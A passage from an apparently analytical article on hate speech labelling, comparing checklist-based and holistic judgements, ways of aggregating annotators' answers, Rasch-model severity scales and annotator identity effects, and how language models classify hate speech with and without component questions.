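By the same calculation, two independent questions joined by AND each need a kappa of about 0.58 for the verdict to match a holistic kappa of 0.50, and three each need about 0.65. If a checklist's questions are only slightly easier than the overall judgement, annotators can therefore agree less on the verdict than if they had judged the text as a whole.

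Questions in real checklists overlap, which can reduce the loss of agreement. Hakimi and colleagues' two questions about TikTok comments overlapped so much that annotators agreed on the verdict as well as they did on the harder question. The laypeople in Zufall and colleagues' study agreed less on the verdict than on the target, which is closer to the pattern in the table.

### Why the necessary conditions hardly mattered

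Girón and colleagues measured how much each question helped their trees separate hateful texts from others. Dehumanisation (Q4) helped most, followed by threats (Q7), slurs and stereotypes (Q3), endorsement (Q9) and incitement (Q8). The two core conditions, protected target (Q1) and derogatory content (Q2), helped little for any training dataset, model size or model family. None of the five printed paths uses either question.

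They attribute this to redundancy between the questions. Text that dehumanises or threatens a group must already have a target and a hostile attitude, so Q1 and Q2 add little once the tree has used the answer about dehumanisation. This explanation is plausible because a tree attributes overlapping information to whichever question it uses first.

The wording of the questions does not fully support it, though. Q4 to Q8 ask about "some group" or "a group", without requiring a protected one. One of xList-Hate's worked examples calls for killing everyone who voted for a certain policy. The checklist describes this as a death threat but does not count political affiliation as a protected characteristic. If the model also found no slur, scapegoating or dehumanisation, the example would follow the same path as the sexual insult in the table and end in a leaf where 48% of the training comments were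 hateful. Q1 should separate such threats from threats against, say, Muslims, but that path does not include Q1.

Redundancy is also one-way, because dehumanisation implies a target but a text can have a target without dehumanising it. Among texts with no dehumanisation, threats or slurs, Q1 and Q2 could still separate a mild insult to a protected group from a harmless remark. Q3 may already separate some of these, because it covers stereotypes as well as slurs.

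Another possible explanation is how the comments were chosen. Kennedy and colleagues estimated in advance which comments referred to an identity group, and heavily undersampled those that did not. A question that gets the same answer for nearly every text cannot separate hateful texts from the rest, even if it asks about a necessary condition for hate speech. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments are hateful and all 300 target a protected group. Gini impurity, the usual measure of how mixed a set of labels is, starts at 0.42, and a question's importance depends on how much it reduces this figure.

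| Question | Comments with a yes | Hateful comments among them | Reduction in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected target, in a sample chosen for mentions of groups | 900 | 300 | 0.02 |
| Protected target, in a more ordinary sample | 400 | 300 | 0.27 |
| Dehumanisation | 250 | 200 | 0.17 |

The target is strictly necessary in both samples, yet it looks unimportant in one and more useful than dehumanisation in the other.

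HateDecide's results suggest that sampling is also only a partial explanation. When one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, judged Measuring Hate Speech comments directly, it labelled almost all of them hateful. The rule "targeting AND abuse" corrected 1,255 of these false alarms, and in 96% of the corrections the model had found abuse but no identity-based target. The targeting question therefore accounted for nearly all the corrections in the same dataset. The rule included no questions about threats or dehumanisation that might have filtered out the same comments, which fits the redundancy explanation.

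The two targeting questions also differ. HateDecide requires language directed at someone because of an innate characteristic. xList-Hate's Q1 asks for much the same, but its heading is "Protected Group Referenced", and its explanation of a worked example about the meaning of a slur says only that the sentence references a protected group. A model that follows this example will answer yes to almost any mention of such a group, including a supportive one. Redundancy and this loose example probably both contribute, and the choice of comments increases their effect. Retraining the trees without the questions on dehumanisation, threats and slurs would show how much Q1 and Q2 can do alone.

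Whatever the cause, the ranking is no reason to drop Q1, the target question, from a checklist. The ranking describes what separated the comments in these datasets, and Q1 may be far more useful on a platform where most hostile posts are ordinary quarrels.

### Fixed or learned rules

A learned rule picks up the labelling habits of a dataset's annotators, including habits that aren't in their guidelines. If the annotators routinely treated insults to women as merely rude, the decision tree will learn to do the same, even if the model answers every checklist question correctly.

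Girón and colleagues argue that the tree resists labelling mistakes, citing the comment with the racial slur. They consider its gold label, "not hate", an error, but the tree gave it the same verdict as other comments with the same answers. This is good evidence that the tree resists isolated mistakes. In a leaf of 500 comments, of which 300 are labelled hateful, one wrong label doesn't change the verdict. But if a shared habit leads annotators to label 51 of those 300 "not hate", the majority flips, and the tree gives the opposite verdict to every future text with those answers.

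A fixed rule does not pick up such habits, but it does reflect how its writer interpreted the definition. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues based their rule on the definition from an earlier dataset whose categories HateXplain had adopted. When their rule disagrees with a HateXplain gold label, the model, the annotators or the borrowed definition could be at fault. Examples can also shape a fixed rule. The German rule took about three hours to build and another four to five to refine against roughly 50 cases from outside the test set.

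A fixed rule is easier to update than a learned one when a policy changes. If a platform decides to protect refugees from insults, it can edit the scope of a fixed rule the same day. With a learned rule, it would have to relabel examples before retraining the decision tree, because the existing labels reflect the old policy. The platform would also struggle to justify some of the tree's verdicts. A user can follow every step of the tree's path, but the only reason for each step is that past annotators tended to label such texts that way.

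A learned rule is the natural choice for research that aims to reproduce an existing dataset's labels. A platform enforcing a written policy has more reason to write the policy's necessary conditions, such as a protected target, directly into the rule. It could still use labelled examples to learn how to weigh the other answers.

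## Combining the answers of several annotators

In most datasets, several people label each text and disagreements are settled by majority vote. With a checklist, a project must either take the majority answer to each question and then apply the combining rule once, or apply the rule to each annotator's answers and then take the majority verdict.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose three annotators consider the post about refugees and bus timetables, and the rule requires a yes to both questions.

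| | Protected target? | Derogatory? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Hate speech |
| Ben | Yes | No | Not hate speech |
| Carla | No | Yes | Not hate speech |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not hate speech |

Ben thinks the post is a petty complaint, and Carla thinks refugees are not a protected group. If the project takes a majority vote on each question, the answer to both is yes, so the post is labelled hate speech. If it takes a majority vote on the annotators' verdicts, the post is not labelled hate speech, because only Ana thinks it meets both conditions.

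When annotators vote on the verdict, a dataset that keeps only the verdicts shows a two-to-one split but not that Ben and Carla objected to different things. If they vote on each question instead, the project team can see that they split once over refugees and once over the word "lazy", and can revise the scope notes accordingly. But voting on each question also gives the post a verdict that two of the three annotators reject.

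### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager noticed it in courts where several judges decide a case together. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, repeat one of Kornhauser and Sager's examples, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge would hold the defendant liable.

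With three required conditions, a majority vote on each question can produce a label that every annotator rejects. Suppose the rule also requires the writer to endorse the message, and each of three annotators answers no to a different question. Every question gets two yeses out of three, so the post is labelled hate speech, although all three annotators think it is not.

Rules joined by OR have the opposite problem. In Balagopalan and colleagues' forum rule, for example, any one of three features is enough for a violation. If one annotator finds a threat, another finds an obscenity and the third finds none of the features, two of the three think the comment breaks the rule, but no single feature has a majority.

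If a checklist flags a text only when every answer is yes, voting on each question flags every text that voting on the annotators' verdicts flags, and sometimes more. This is because when most annotators answer yes to every question, each question has a majority of yeses. If a single yes is enough to flag a text, voting on questions flags the same texts or fewer. A study that compares a checklist with holistic labels should therefore report whether it voted on questions or on verdicts, since the choice can make the checklist look stricter or more lenient even when the answers are the same.

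### Why a different voting threshold does not help

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that has to answer at least two independent questions and also decide whether both answers are yes. They look for a voting method with three properties:

- It works for any combination of answers, as long as each person's own answers are consistent.
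- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It treats all questions alike, so the group's answer to each depends only on how people answered that question, and in the same way every time.

No method with these three properties can guarantee that the group's answers are both complete and consistent. Majority voting has all three, and in the table the majority contradicts itself by answering yes to the target, yes to the derogatory content, and no to the combination. Accepting only unanimous answers avoids the contradiction but leaves a question unanswered whenever annotators disagree.

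Mongin (2012) insists that this problem differs from the doctrinal paradox, in which two procedures give different results. Here, a group that votes on everything contradicts itself. The contradiction can appear in a dataset that publishes the majority answer to each question alongside a majority verdict. Someone who finds a text marked "target: yes, derogatory: yes, hate speech: no" may think it is a typing error or that the annotators made an exception.

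A project can avoid this by giving up one of the properties. It can vote only on the questions and derive the verdict from them, which means no longer treating the verdict like the other questions. It can also let one person review and settle the labels, as in Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter audit, but then the annotators' answers no longer count equally.

The remaining option is to avoid the troublesome combinations of answers, perhaps by having annotators discuss their disagreements. List and Pettit describe a condition under which an odd number of people can safely use majority voting. It must be possible to line them up so that, on each question and on the verdict, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The majority answers then match those of the person in the middle. Annotators who differ only in how readily they say yes meet this condition. Ana, Ben and Carla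 do not meet it, because their answers to the two questions require Ana to stand between Ben and Carla, who both say no on the verdict while Ana says yes.

### Which order is more accurate

In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) asked which order is more likely to give the right answer. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department deciding whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. The model assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right on each question and that all errors are independent.

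Suppose three annotators are each independently right 80% of the time on each of two questions. On any one question, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

For a text that meets both conditions:

- Voting on questions finds it if the majority is right both times: 0.896² ≈ 0.80.
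- Voting on verdicts finds it if at least two annotators each get both answers right. One annotator does so with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and at least two of three do so with probability 0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 ≈ 0.70.

For a text that meets only one condition:

- Voting on questions wrongly flags it if the majority is right about the condition it meets and wrong about the other: 0.896 × 0.104 ≈ 0.09.
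- Voting on verdicts wrongly flags it if at least two annotators make that pair of judgements. One annotator does so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and at least two of three do so with probability 0.16³ + 3 × 0.16² × 0.84 ≈ 0.07.

| Chance of flagging a text that meets | Both conditions | One condition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Three annotators, voting on verdicts | 70% | 7% | 0.5% |
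| Three annotators, voting on questions | 80% | 9% | 1.1% |
| Three annotators, yes only if unanimous | 26% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

In the last row, the order makes no difference, because all the annotators answer yes to both questions exactly when all their verdicts are yes. But one mistaken no is enough for a hateful text to be labelled not hateful.

Voting on questions finds more hateful texts than voting on verdicts does, but it also wrongly flags more harmless ones, so the better choice depends on how common hate speech is. If the two conditions are equally common and independent of each other, voting on questions leads to fewer errors with these three annotators when more than about 14% of texts meet both conditions, and voting on verdicts leads to fewer when the share is lower.

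Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on questions is more accurate in most settings. Voting on verdicts tends to do better when there are few voters, when voters are less accurate, and when few cases meet the conditions. Labelling ordinary social media posts is such a setting, since projects often use three annotators per text and hate speech is rare. Suppose 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful, as in the Twitter audit, and the rest meet neither condition. Voting on questions correctly flags 233 hateful tweets and wrongly flags about 1,080 others. Voting on verdicts correctly flags 204 and wrongly flags about 470. Whether 29 more hateful tweets are worth about 610 more false alarms depends on what happens to flagged tweets.

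Adding annotators doesn't always help. If annotators judge each condition correctly only 70% of the time, each one recognises both conditions in just 49% of hateful texts. A majority vote on the overall verdicts of 101 such annotators would find about 42% of hateful texts, fewer than one annotator would. A separate majority vote on each question would find more than 99%.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also prove that voting on questions is always more likely than voting on verdicts to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. Some of the accuracy of verdict voting comes from annotators who reach the right verdict despite answering a question wrongly. When a text meets only one of the two conditions, an annotator in the example correctly says "not hate speech" 84% of the time but gets both answers right only 64% of the time. A project that shows its component answers to moderators or users therefore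 has an extra reason to vote on questions.

One disadvantage of voting on each question is that the result can depend on how finely the checklist divides the concept. Suppose Ana sees a slur in a post, Ben sees a stereotype, and Carla sees neither. If one question covers both slurs and stereotypes, as Q3 of xList-Hate does, it gets two yeses and passes. If the checklist has a separate question for each, both fail by two votes to one. Splitting Q3 would make the answers more informative, but a project that votes on questions would then find fewer attacks, even if the annotators noticed the same things. Each annotator's own verdict would stay the same.

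Voting on questions is also easier to manipulate. An annotator who knows the rule and wants a post to stay up can answer no to a question when the correct answer is yes, in case the other annotators accept both conditions.

Applying these results to hate speech labels is an inference from voting theory, and real annotators do not fit its assumptions well. They make some of the same mistakes, so a majority vote corrects fewer errors than calculated. Checklist questions also overlap, and where they overlap as much as in Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, the two orders of combining answers would rarely produce different labels. If a dataset keeps each annotator's answers, researchers could measure the difference without new labelling by counting the votes both ways and comparing the results with expert verdicts.

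### A scale instead of a vote

Kennedy and colleagues, who created the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, use every annotator's answers to estimate how hateful a comment is on a continuous scale, rather than taking a vote. Their method, the faceted Rasch model, comes from educational testing, where examiners want to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the marker.

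Annotators judged each comment on ten items. Nine have five graded answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the tenth, on hate speech overall, offers yes, no or unclear. The table lists the items from easiest to hardest. The harder the item, the more hateful a comment must be to get a hateful answer. The last column comes from *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) and covers only comments that target Black or white people.

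| Item | What annotators judge | Difficulty | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative or positive the comment is | −2.62 | 0.38 |
| Respect | Whether it is respectful towards the group | −2.26 | 0.38 |
| Attack or defend | Whether it attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 0.35 |
| Insult | Whether it insults the group | −0.94 | 0.36 |
| Status | Whether it calls the group inferior or superior | −0.51 | 0.44 |
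| Dehumanise | Whether it dehumanises the group | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Humiliate | Whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 | Not given |
| Hate speech | Whether it meets a stated definition of hate speech | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Violence | Whether it calls for violence against the group | 2.22 | 0.63 |
| Genocide | Whether it calls for killing many of the group | 3.11 | 0.66 |

Annotators agreed more on the overall hate speech question than on six of the narrower items. This is evidence against the idea that people always agree more on narrower questions, but the comparison is not a fair test. The overall question came with a definition and had fewer possible answers. The same people also answered all the items, so the narrower ones may have shaped their overall judgement.

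The yes/no formula in the previous section is a special case of the full model:

log(chance of an answer / chance of the next milder answer) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the item − severity of the annotator − size of the step

The step is the extra difficulty of moving up to that answer, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1 and, for simplicity, the humiliation item allows only yes or no. An annotator with a severity of −0.5 has a 70% chance of saying yes, while one with a severity of 1 has a 35% chance. If the first says yes and the second says no, a vote is tied, but the model can explain much of the disagreement by their different severities, which it has estimated from their answers to other comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore argue that annotators do not have to agree, as long as each is consistent.

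Estimating an annotator's severity takes care, because someone who often says yes may be easily offended or may have received unusually hateful comments. Each annotator labelled 20 new comments and six from a fixed reference set that ranged from supportive remarks to calls for genocide. Four people labelled each new comment. This overlap linked all the annotators and comments in a single network, so the model could estimate every annotator's severity on the same scale. The median annotator took 49 minutes and everyone earned $7, so four sets of answers to a new comment cost about $1.40 in pay.

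Kennedy and colleagues kept 7,619 of the 11,143 annotators. They removed people whose answers were too erratic or too uniform, and people who reported an identity group in fewer than 20% of the comments they labelled, since the reference set alone ensured that at least 23% contained one. They also removed people with extreme severity estimates. This last step is harder to justify, because the method is meant to accommodate differences in severity and some of those people may have consistently held unusual views.

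### What the scale measures

The scale's reliability was 0.94, which means that about 6% of the variation in comment scores came from estimation error. Reliability measures precision, so it can't be compared with an agreement coefficient, and it doesn't show that the scale measures hate speech correctly. The items' order of difficulty is better evidence of that, because it was roughly as expected, with genocide and violence at the top.

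The reference comments' average score also rose with each level of the researchers' theory. One supportive remark scored −2.99, a comment calling people cockroaches scored 1.51, and a call to deport or kill an ethnic group scored 2.69. But scores barely differed between hostility and dehumanisation, or between violence and genocide. Annotators had trouble telling some of the graded answers apart, so the researchers merged several.

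Agreement on the overall hate speech item explained only 36% of the variation in the scores. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a yes/no item is a poor substitute for the scale. That is true for measuring how extreme a comment is, since four people may all say yes to both a crude insult and a call for genocide, but it doesn't mean that the yes/no item is worse for deciding whether a comment breaks a rule.

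The researchers also trained language models to score new comments. One version of RoBERTa, a model often used to classify text, predicted the score directly, while another predicted the ten answers and then converted them into a score. Both versions' predictions correlated at about 0.84 with the actual scores. Predicting the separate answers therefore lost little accuracy, and it let users see which answers produced a score.

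A single score can still hide disagreement about which conditions a comment meets. In a Rasch model, an annotator's contribution to a comment's score depends on the total of their answers, not on which items received them. Suppose one annotator rates a comment as insulting but not humiliating, and another with the same severity does the reverse. If their other answers match, they contribute equally to the score, although they disagree about what is wrong with the comment. The dataset keeps their separate answers, so anyone can check for such disagreement.

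The scale also leaves out disagreement about targets. Annotators who thought a comment targeted no identity group skipped most of the items, so the comment received fewer answers instead of a directly lower score. Sachdeva and colleagues report reasonably good agreement on whether a comment targeted people by religion (alpha = 0.80) or race (0.67), but less for national origin or citizenship (0.57), the category that includes immigrants.

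### Annotators' own identities

The model gives each annotator one severity for all comments. Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether an annotator's severity depends on whom the comment targets. They fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, then compared the two severity estimates for each of 4,276 annotators who had labelled both kinds.

When a comment targeting Black people and one targeting white people were estimated to be equally hateful, the typical Black annotator's odds of choosing a more hateful answer over the next milder one were 1.42 times as high for the comment targeting Black people. That would raise a 50% probability to 59%. The ratio for the typical white annotator was 0.97, or almost no difference. Individuals varied widely in both groups, and in a further analysis most annotators showed no statistically significant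 leaning.

A broader analysis of eight racial groups found that annotators were usually more likely to give answers indicating hate when a comment targeted their own group. The evidence was strong for Black and white annotators and weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. The effect was not significant for Latinx annotators, despite plenty of data. Liberals were also more likely than conservatives to find hate in comments about Black people, as were women compared with men, non-religious annotators compared with Christians, and queer annotators compared with straight annotators.

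Answers to separate items can show differences between annotators that a holistic label would miss. More than 50 people labelled a comment claiming that women don't need to be funny because they can have sex without being funny. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both generally agreed that it was not hate speech.

Majority voting can also hide the views of the people a comment is about. If a tenth of the annotators in a pool belong to the targeted group, they form a majority in only 2.8% of randomly chosen panels of three. The Rasch model uses everyone's answers, but it gives each annotator a single severity, so it cannot represent someone who is stricter only about comments on their own group. Sachdeva and colleagues' extended model can, because it adds a term for each combination of annotator group and target group.

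Such a term measures a difference but does not show whose judgement is better, so Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling it bias. They still recommend training annotators from the majority group to notice what members of the targeted group notice, partly so that projects do not leave the labelling of abuse to its targets. They base this recommendation on their view that people who have experienced such abuse understand it better, but their analysis did not test that view.

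## Language models with a checklist and without one

A language model can label thousands of texts with a checklist and then label them again without one, so there is far more evidence about models' accuracy than about people's. The two largest studies had conflicting results. Girón and colleagues found that xList-Hate beat direct classification for almost every model and dataset. In HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues found that component questions lowered a model's score more often than they raised it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies gave the models that classified directly.

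### How a model answers a checklist

A program can ask a model each question in a separate call, ask them all in one call, or ask them one after another in the same conversation. Girón and colleagues make ten separate calls per text, so that a yes to the slur question cannot make the model more likely to answer yes to the dehumanisation question. In HateDecide, the models that run locally also answer each question separately, but the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, return all their answers at once in a fixed format. In a conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers, so one mistake may lead to another.

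The prompts also differ in how much guidance they include. In xList-Hate, each question comes with a scope note and up to ten worked examples. A HateDecide prompt contains the definition, the combining rule and an explanation of what each answer means, but no worked examples. The commercial models also do not write the short justification that xList-Hate requires.

Some models refuse to discuss hateful text, and small ones often answer in the wrong format. Leaving out texts without a usable answer would distort the results, because the most hateful texts are probably the most likely to trigger a refusal. Girón and colleagues therefore force an answer by taking the model's response, adding the tag that should open its answer, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 3% and "No" 1%, the program records a yes, even though the model would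 almost certainly have written something else. This produces ten answers for every text, but an answer forced after a refusal may be little better than a guess.

Melis and colleagues had the same problem with a Mistral model, and used software that restricts the model to permitted labels. The software also changed the setting for how random the model's output is, so the Mistral results are not perfectly comparable with those of their other models. Many of HateDecide's models cannot refuse, because the program reads only the scores they give to the permitted answers.

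### Checklists before chatbots

Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, used a model trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. The model reads a post together with a hypothesis, such as "That contains hate speech", and predicts whether the post supports or contradicts it. With this hypothesis alone, the model classified 79.4% of HateCheck cases correctly. Changing the wording to "That is hateful" lowered accuracy to 66.6%.

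After studying the errors, they added further hypotheses that could overrule the first verdict:

- A target filter changes "hate" to "not hate" unless the text is about a protected group.
- A counterspeech filter looks for hateful quotations and checks whether the rest of the post supports them.
- A filter for reclaimed slurs changes "hate" to "not hate" if the text is about the writer.
- A check for dehumanising comparisons changes "not hate" to "hate" if the text mentions a protected group, is negative, and is about animals such as rats or insects, or about a plague.

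Together they raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on HateCheck and by 10 points on ETHOS, a set of 997 YouTube and Reddit comments that had not been used to design them.

Most of the gain on ETHOS came from the target filter. On HateCheck, the same filter raised accuracy on abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions, from 11% to 95%. But it lowered accuracy on hate expressed with slurs from 85% to 71%, presumably because the model didn't always connect the slur with the group. It also lowered accuracy when writers replaced letters with numbers to disguise words.

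The counterspeech filter raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, but made no difference on ETHOS. It also ignored any hate speech outside the quotation marks. When Goldzycher and Schneider made it check the surrounding text as well, the whole gain disappeared, because the model classified angry condemnation as hate. The check for dehumanising comparisons had almost no effect, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) left it out when testing the other three.

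### xList-Hate and direct classification

Girón and colleagues tested eight openly available models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. The models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. For direct classification, each model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a text was hate speech, and the score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". For the checklist, a decision tree turned the model's ten answers into a score.

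Trees were trained on Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and Stormfront. Each test of the checklist on one of these datasets used only the trees trained on the other two, so the checklist could not benefit from having learned how that dataset was labelled. The table shows AUCs averaged over the eight models.

| Test dataset | Direct classification | Checklist | Range of changes across models |
|---|---|---|---|
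| ETHOS | 0.81 | 0.86 | +0.005 to +0.079 |
| HateCheck | 0.82 | 0.89 | +0.024 to +0.115 |
| HateXplain | 0.61 | 0.74 | −0.015 to +0.197 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.67 | 0.77 | +0.035 to +0.148 |
| Stormfront | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.018 to +0.106 |

The checklist had the higher AUC in 37 of 40 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions came from the smallest model. On HateXplain it did little better than guessing by either method (0.53 and 0.52), so it probably couldn't answer the component questions reliably. The third exception was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Stormfront. Girón and colleagues used a version so heavily compressed that it took up less memory than the 3-billion-parameter model, and they suggest it did badly because of the compression.

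The checklist helped most where direct classification was weakest, on HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech.

### xList-Hate and fine-tuned models

A project with labelled texts could also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on those texts to predict the labels. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned the same eight models on each of the three training datasets. On new texts from the dataset used for training, the fine-tuned models beat the checklist in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other.

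In absolute terms, the fine-tuned models usually did better than the checklist even on unfamiliar data, which the checklist should cope with better. In 16 of the 24 cases, the fine-tuned model had a higher average AUC on the datasets it had not trained on. Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as more robust across datasets.

The claim of robustness rests largely on a measure called relative AUC:

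relative AUC = AUC on an unfamiliar dataset / AUC on the training dataset × 100

It measures how much of its original performance a method keeps, so a method can improve its relative AUC by doing worse on the dataset it trained on. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, shows the problem:

| AUC | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck |
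|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The fine-tuned model is better than the checklist on every dataset, but its average relative AUC is lower, at 97% compared with 105%. The published averages are 99.5% and 110%, apparently because the published table divides the HateCheck scores by the HateXplain scores instead of the Measuring Hate Speech ones. The highest relative AUC in the paper, 194%, belongs to a small model whose AUC was 0.15 on its own training dataset and 0.29 on the others, both far worse than guessing.

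There is better evidence that the checklist is steadier when the training data vary. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had these average AUCs on unfamiliar datasets:

| Training dataset | Checklist | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Stormfront | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| HateXplain | 0.90 | 0.66 |

After fine-tuning on HateXplain, this model's AUC on HateCheck was 0.52, close to chance. A decision tree that sees only ten yes/no answers cannot learn to rely on words particular to one dataset, which limits how badly it can go wrong. A team that distrusts its training labels might therefore accept a slightly lower score in good conditions to reduce the risk of a score near chance in bad ones.

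The checklist also compares well with older and smaller classifiers. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned four BERT-type models, and on unfamiliar datasets each had a lower average AUC than the checklist did with any model of at least 3 billion parameters. Paschalides and colleagues also found that a small fine-tuned model transferred poorly. It had a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 on the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.27 on HateCheck after training on Measuring Hate Speech.

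### HateDecide gave both methods the same instructions

Paschalides and colleagues tested ten models. Six were configurations of decision models, which score a fixed set of answers and choose one instead of writing text. The other four were CoPE, a model trained to apply written moderation policies; BART, the type of model Goldzycher and Schneider used; and the two commercial models.

The study's main strength is that both methods received the same policy text, which contained the definition, the combining rule, and all the component questions with explanations. For direct classification, the model answered only whether the text was hate speech under this policy. For the checklist, it answered the component questions and a program applied the rule. BART received the same information in a different form. The input for direct classification therefore included the checklist too, which makes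 the method much like holistic labelling by annotators who have studied detailed guidelines.

The table gives each model's macro-F1 with direct classification, followed by the change in percentage points when it answered the component questions.

| Model | Dynamically Generated | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.83 (+1.6) | 0.69 (−0.9) | 0.74 (−0.9) | 0.96 (−0.4) |
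| Laya | 0.66 (−12.1) | 0.70 (+3.7) | 0.73 (+4.2) | 0.70 (−1.1) |
| Decider | 0.59 (−3.3) | 0.80 (−9.3) | 0.68 (+2.8) | 0.73 (−34.0) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 (+5.6) | 0.22 (+35.8) | 0.42 (+4.0) | 0.48 (−7.2) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.67 (−1.9) | 0.72 (−3.8) | 0.69 (+0.7) | 0.78 (−2.8) |
| Bespoke-Nimble | 0.74 (−3.8) | 0.58 (−3.5) | 0.52 (+1.3) | 0.78 (+0.5) |
| CoPE | 0.83 (−0.2) | 0.68 (−0.9) | 0.64 (−0.3) | 0.94 (+0.4) |
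| BART | 0.36 (+3.9) | 0.20 (0.0) | 0.24 (+0.2) | 0.41 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 (−0.7) | 0.69 (−6.4) | 0.68 (−5.6) | 0.97 (−2.4) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 (−0.2) | 0.68 (+0.2) | 0.78 (−5.7) | 0.98 (+0.2) |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, so the researchers resampled the test texts 10,000 times to measure how much each difference varied, and used a stricter significance threshold because there were many comparisons. On the first three datasets, the component questions significantly raised macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 11, while the other 13 were inconclusive. On HateCheck, the questions helped none of the ten models and significantly hurt three.

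The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, because it came from Qwen3.5-2B, the model that called almost every Measuring Hate Speech comment hateful. Even with the component questions, it scored only 0.58, compared with 0.43 for calling every comment harmless. Laya's gains on Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain are better evidence for the checklist, because Laya was already a reasonable classifier on both.

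Neither commercial model gained significantly on any dataset. The component questions led to more false alarms, a particular problem for Luna, which already had too many. When Luna classified HateXplain posts directly, it found 94% of the hateful ones, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

Five of the six significant gains came mainly from fewer false alarms. The exception was Jev's gain on the Dynamically Generated dataset, where it correctly identified 112 more hateful texts. The largest loss came from missed hate speech. Decider identified 76% of hateful HateCheck texts when it classified them directly, but only 17% when the hateful label required a yes for both targeting and abuse.

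### Which questions models answer well

HateDecide cannot show how often the models answered the component questions correctly, because nobody has labelled the test texts with the right answers. But Paschalides and colleagues tested the decision models on three related tasks that have human labels.

| Task | Possible answers | Macro-F1 across six decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Which protected group does a HateCheck text refer to? | 7 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
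| Is the hate aimed at a whole group or at an individual? | 2 | 0.27 to 0.69 |
| What form does the hateful conduct take in a Dynamically Generated text? | 6 | 0.19 to 0.54 |

Models identified the targeted group far more reliably than the conduct. Similarly, laypeople in the EU law project agreed much more on whether a post had a protected target than on whether it incited hatred.

The tasks were not equally hard, though. Most HateCheck texts are templates with the name of a group filled in, so the model often only has to read the name. Posts containing "those people" or a code word instead would be harder to label. The conduct task has six categories, three of which together cover under 5% of the texts but count for half of the macro-F1 score. Even after training on thousands of examples with conduct labels, a small classifier scored only 0.47.

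Explaining the answer options roughly doubled Jev's scores on the two harder tasks but made no difference to its score for identifying the group. A model therefore needs little help to recognise that a text is about Muslims, for example, and someone writing a checklist for it should spend most effort on the scope notes for conduct questions, such as explaining where insult ends and dehumanisation begins.

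### Giving a model the definition without splitting it

A model might gain from the information in a checklist even if it gives its verdict in one step. Several experiments have tested this.

Paschalides and colleagues compared direct classification with and without a dataset's definition, using seven models and four datasets. The definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 8 of 28 comparisons and lowered it in 8. It changed up to 28% of a model's labels, so the models responded to it.

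Melis and colleagues varied the definition more systematically. They built 17 versions, some much more detailed than others, from the elements of their taxonomy. Three models classified 3,901 texts from each of three datasets in a single step. The table gives macro-F1 with no definition, with the dataset's own definition, and with the best of the 17.

| Model | HateCheck | Dynamically Generated | Measuring Hate Speech |
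|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 / 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.76 |

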